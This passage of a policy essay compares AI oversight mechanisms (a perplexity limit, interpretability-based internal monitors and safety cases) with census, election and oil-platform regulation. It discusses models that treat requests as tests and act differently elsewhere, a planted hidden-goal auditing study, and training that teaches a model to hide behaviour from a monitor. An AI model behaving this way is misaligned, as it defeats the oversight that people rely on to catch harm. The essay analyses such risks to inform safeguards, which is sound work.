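Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stay below a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

Most monitoring today relies on what a model writes, including its reasoning before an answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic worries that this will stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A monitor that reads internal activity could detect things a model never writes down.

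One method, the Jacobian lens, turns the numbers that a model computes at each layer into a score for every word the model might produce. Researchers measure how much a small change in each number would affect each word, and average this over many passages. These averages are the weights used to calculate the scores.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, 2 and 1. If the weights for "test" are 3 and 1, its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the weights for "customer" are −1 and 2, its score is −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. The lens displays "test" because its score is higher. If the model is apparently serving a real customer, staff might suspect that it is treating the request as a test and would act differently elsewhere.

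The averaging causes errors because some passages give very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts internal activity into groups, calculates separate weights for each group, and mostly discards those that give poor readings. It worked better in their tests, but they present this as early work.

Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on released models on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025.

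Researchers can test prototype oversight tools on a model with a known fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using the model's internal activity, its training data or both. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. This is evidence that access matters, but a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

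The main parameter is the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 1,090 alerts, of which only 90 are real. If the company lowers the sensitivity, the monitor might catch 60 harmful actions and raise 100 false alarms. Staff could then investigate every alert carefully, but 40 harmful actions would go unnoticed.

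A company could also ruin a good monitor by training a model against it. If the company penalised the model for every alert, training would reward any change that stopped the alerts, including one that only hid the behaviour from the monitor.

### Safety cases, from oil platforms to AI

Even a reliable monitor doesn't provide enough evidence to decide whether a company should release a model. A safety case is one way to combine its results with other evidence.

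The best-known use of safety cases began after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this, but staff had stopped following it properly. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring each operator to identify how its platform could fail and argue that it had controlled the risks. Britain made this law in 1992. By November 1995 the regulator had accepted a safety case for every installation, and an operator without one could not continue.

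A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. That could depend on three smaller ones:

1. The model fails at the hardest steps of an attack.
2. The testers tried hard enough to draw out its full ability.
3. Nobody will be able to add the missing skill cheaply after release.

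If the three claims are independent and reviewers are 95% confident of each, they should be only about 86% confident that all three are true (0.95³). They might need to be far more confident than that before allowing a release that could cause a catastrophe.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to test, but the argument fails once models become capable enough. A developer then has to rely on controls or good behaviour, for which the evidence is weaker and includes the unproven monitors.

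Safety cases also face institutional obstacles. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses what would still have to happen before they could substantially inform decisions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long warned that people who set out to prove a system safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She has also found little research on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

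The worst outcomes closely resemble nominal adoption. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Air Force had commissioned a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The preparers had completed the document without looking hard for reasons to ground the plane.

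AI developers have begun to use safety cases or something close to them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework requires a company body to judge a safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a published report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, and METR reviewed the report. The UK's AI Security Institute has helped write safety case templates. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice explain to regulators why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable, but they generally don't need the regulators' approval before release. Oil platforms do need a regulator's approval, and that approval is the part of the mechanism that can change a decision.

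### Duties, costs and removal

| | Perplexity limit | Internal monitor | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duty | A voluntary pledge to develop safety standards | The company's need to control its own agents | Duties to assess and reduce risk, as in the EU's AI Act |
| What outsiders could check | The score, on a shared text | Whether it finds planted problems | The evidence for each smaller claim |
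| Who sets the parameter | Undecided | The developer | The developer, or a regulator if one must approve |
| Who pays | Developers close to the limit | The developer, in computing and staff | The developer and its reviewers |
| Who could remove it | Any developer that leaves | The developer | The developer, unless a law requires it |
| Nominal adoption | A worse score for an equally capable model | Alerts that no one has to act on | An argument written after the decision |

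Internal monitors are closest to work that companies already do. Developers have their own reasons to catch an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, because the break-in can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The perplexity limit has a much weaker basis. Altman connected it to the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, but that pledge doesn't commit anyone to this measure and is much weaker than the Census Bureau's statutory duty of confidentiality.

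Engineers can't calculate where a perplexity limit should be, just as they couldn't derive the right epsilon for the census. OpenAI's leaders believe that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. These choices matter more than the choice of measure, because a government could replace a poor measure later if it already had someone to enforce the limit.

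A limit would stop the leading companies while the others caught up, which gives the leaders a reason to insist that everyone join. Some have already slowed down alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November. Those pauses show that stopping is possible, but the companies' executives could have ended them at any time.

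### Where the comparison with the older cases weakens

Election officials who doubt a machine count can check it against the paper ballots, but nobody has a record of what an AI model will do in a situation it hasn't met. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it makes AI oversight harder to adopt. Tests provide only limited evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a model that takes a million actions daily. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tests.) Even this limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may not be true.

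Officials can still test parts of the system, for example by checking whether a monitor catches planted sabotage. They should describe a good result as evidence of how those parts did on the tests, not of the model's safety in general. Georgia's claims about its election audits show how easily officials blur this distinction, even when they have ballots to check.

Because expertise is concentrated in the companies, they can start using a mechanism more easily, but outsiders have more difficulty checking it. Anthropic could turn its own research into monitors without waiting for a government to hire experts. Outsiders depend on what the company lets them see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open arrangement, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that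 the evidence could help other developers. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge METR's conclusions for themselves.

The Census Bureau also held data that its critics couldn't see, so AI companies differ from it mainly in degree. But the Bureau was not racing a competitor and could publish its source code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. That would help with checking, provided the evaluators can also report unfavourable findings.

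Having only a few adopters neither helps nor hurts monitors and safety cases, because a single company can use them without waiting for others. It makes a shared limit easier to agree on, because a handful of chief executives can meet in one room, but it also makes the agreement fragile. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping to a limit for a year, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is 59%. In practice, one departure would encourage others. By contrast, thousands of cities could drop participatory budgeting without making it harder for the rest to continue.

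Having few companies also makes it harder to learn what works. Shipan and Volden could compare 675 cities, but no statistical method will reveal much from data on five companies that watch one another closely.

The speed of AI development also makes adoption harder. Colorado spent seven years on pilots while its elections stayed much the same. A pilot of that length at an AI company would outlast dozens of models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, lists three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. At the recent pace, developers would reach a perplexity limit set 0.05 below the best current model in about four months, compared with more than two years at the pace before 2026.

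Fixed numbers in law go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Anthropic may still have duties under the law because of its other models, but a newer company could build an equally capable model without ever exceeding the threshold.

Frequent releases do have one advantage, since a regulator could learn from several rounds a year, while the Census Bureau gets one chance a decade. To use that advantage, a law could fix the duty and who enforces it, and require a named body to review the numerical thresholds every few months. The law could also set thresholds that don't depend on the technology. Colorado didn't need a new risk limit when its counties bought new scanners, because the limit applied to wrong election results rather than to machines. A requirement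 that monitors catch a set share of planted sabotage attempts would probably last longer than a limit on a training score, though testers would have to keep finding new ways to plant them.
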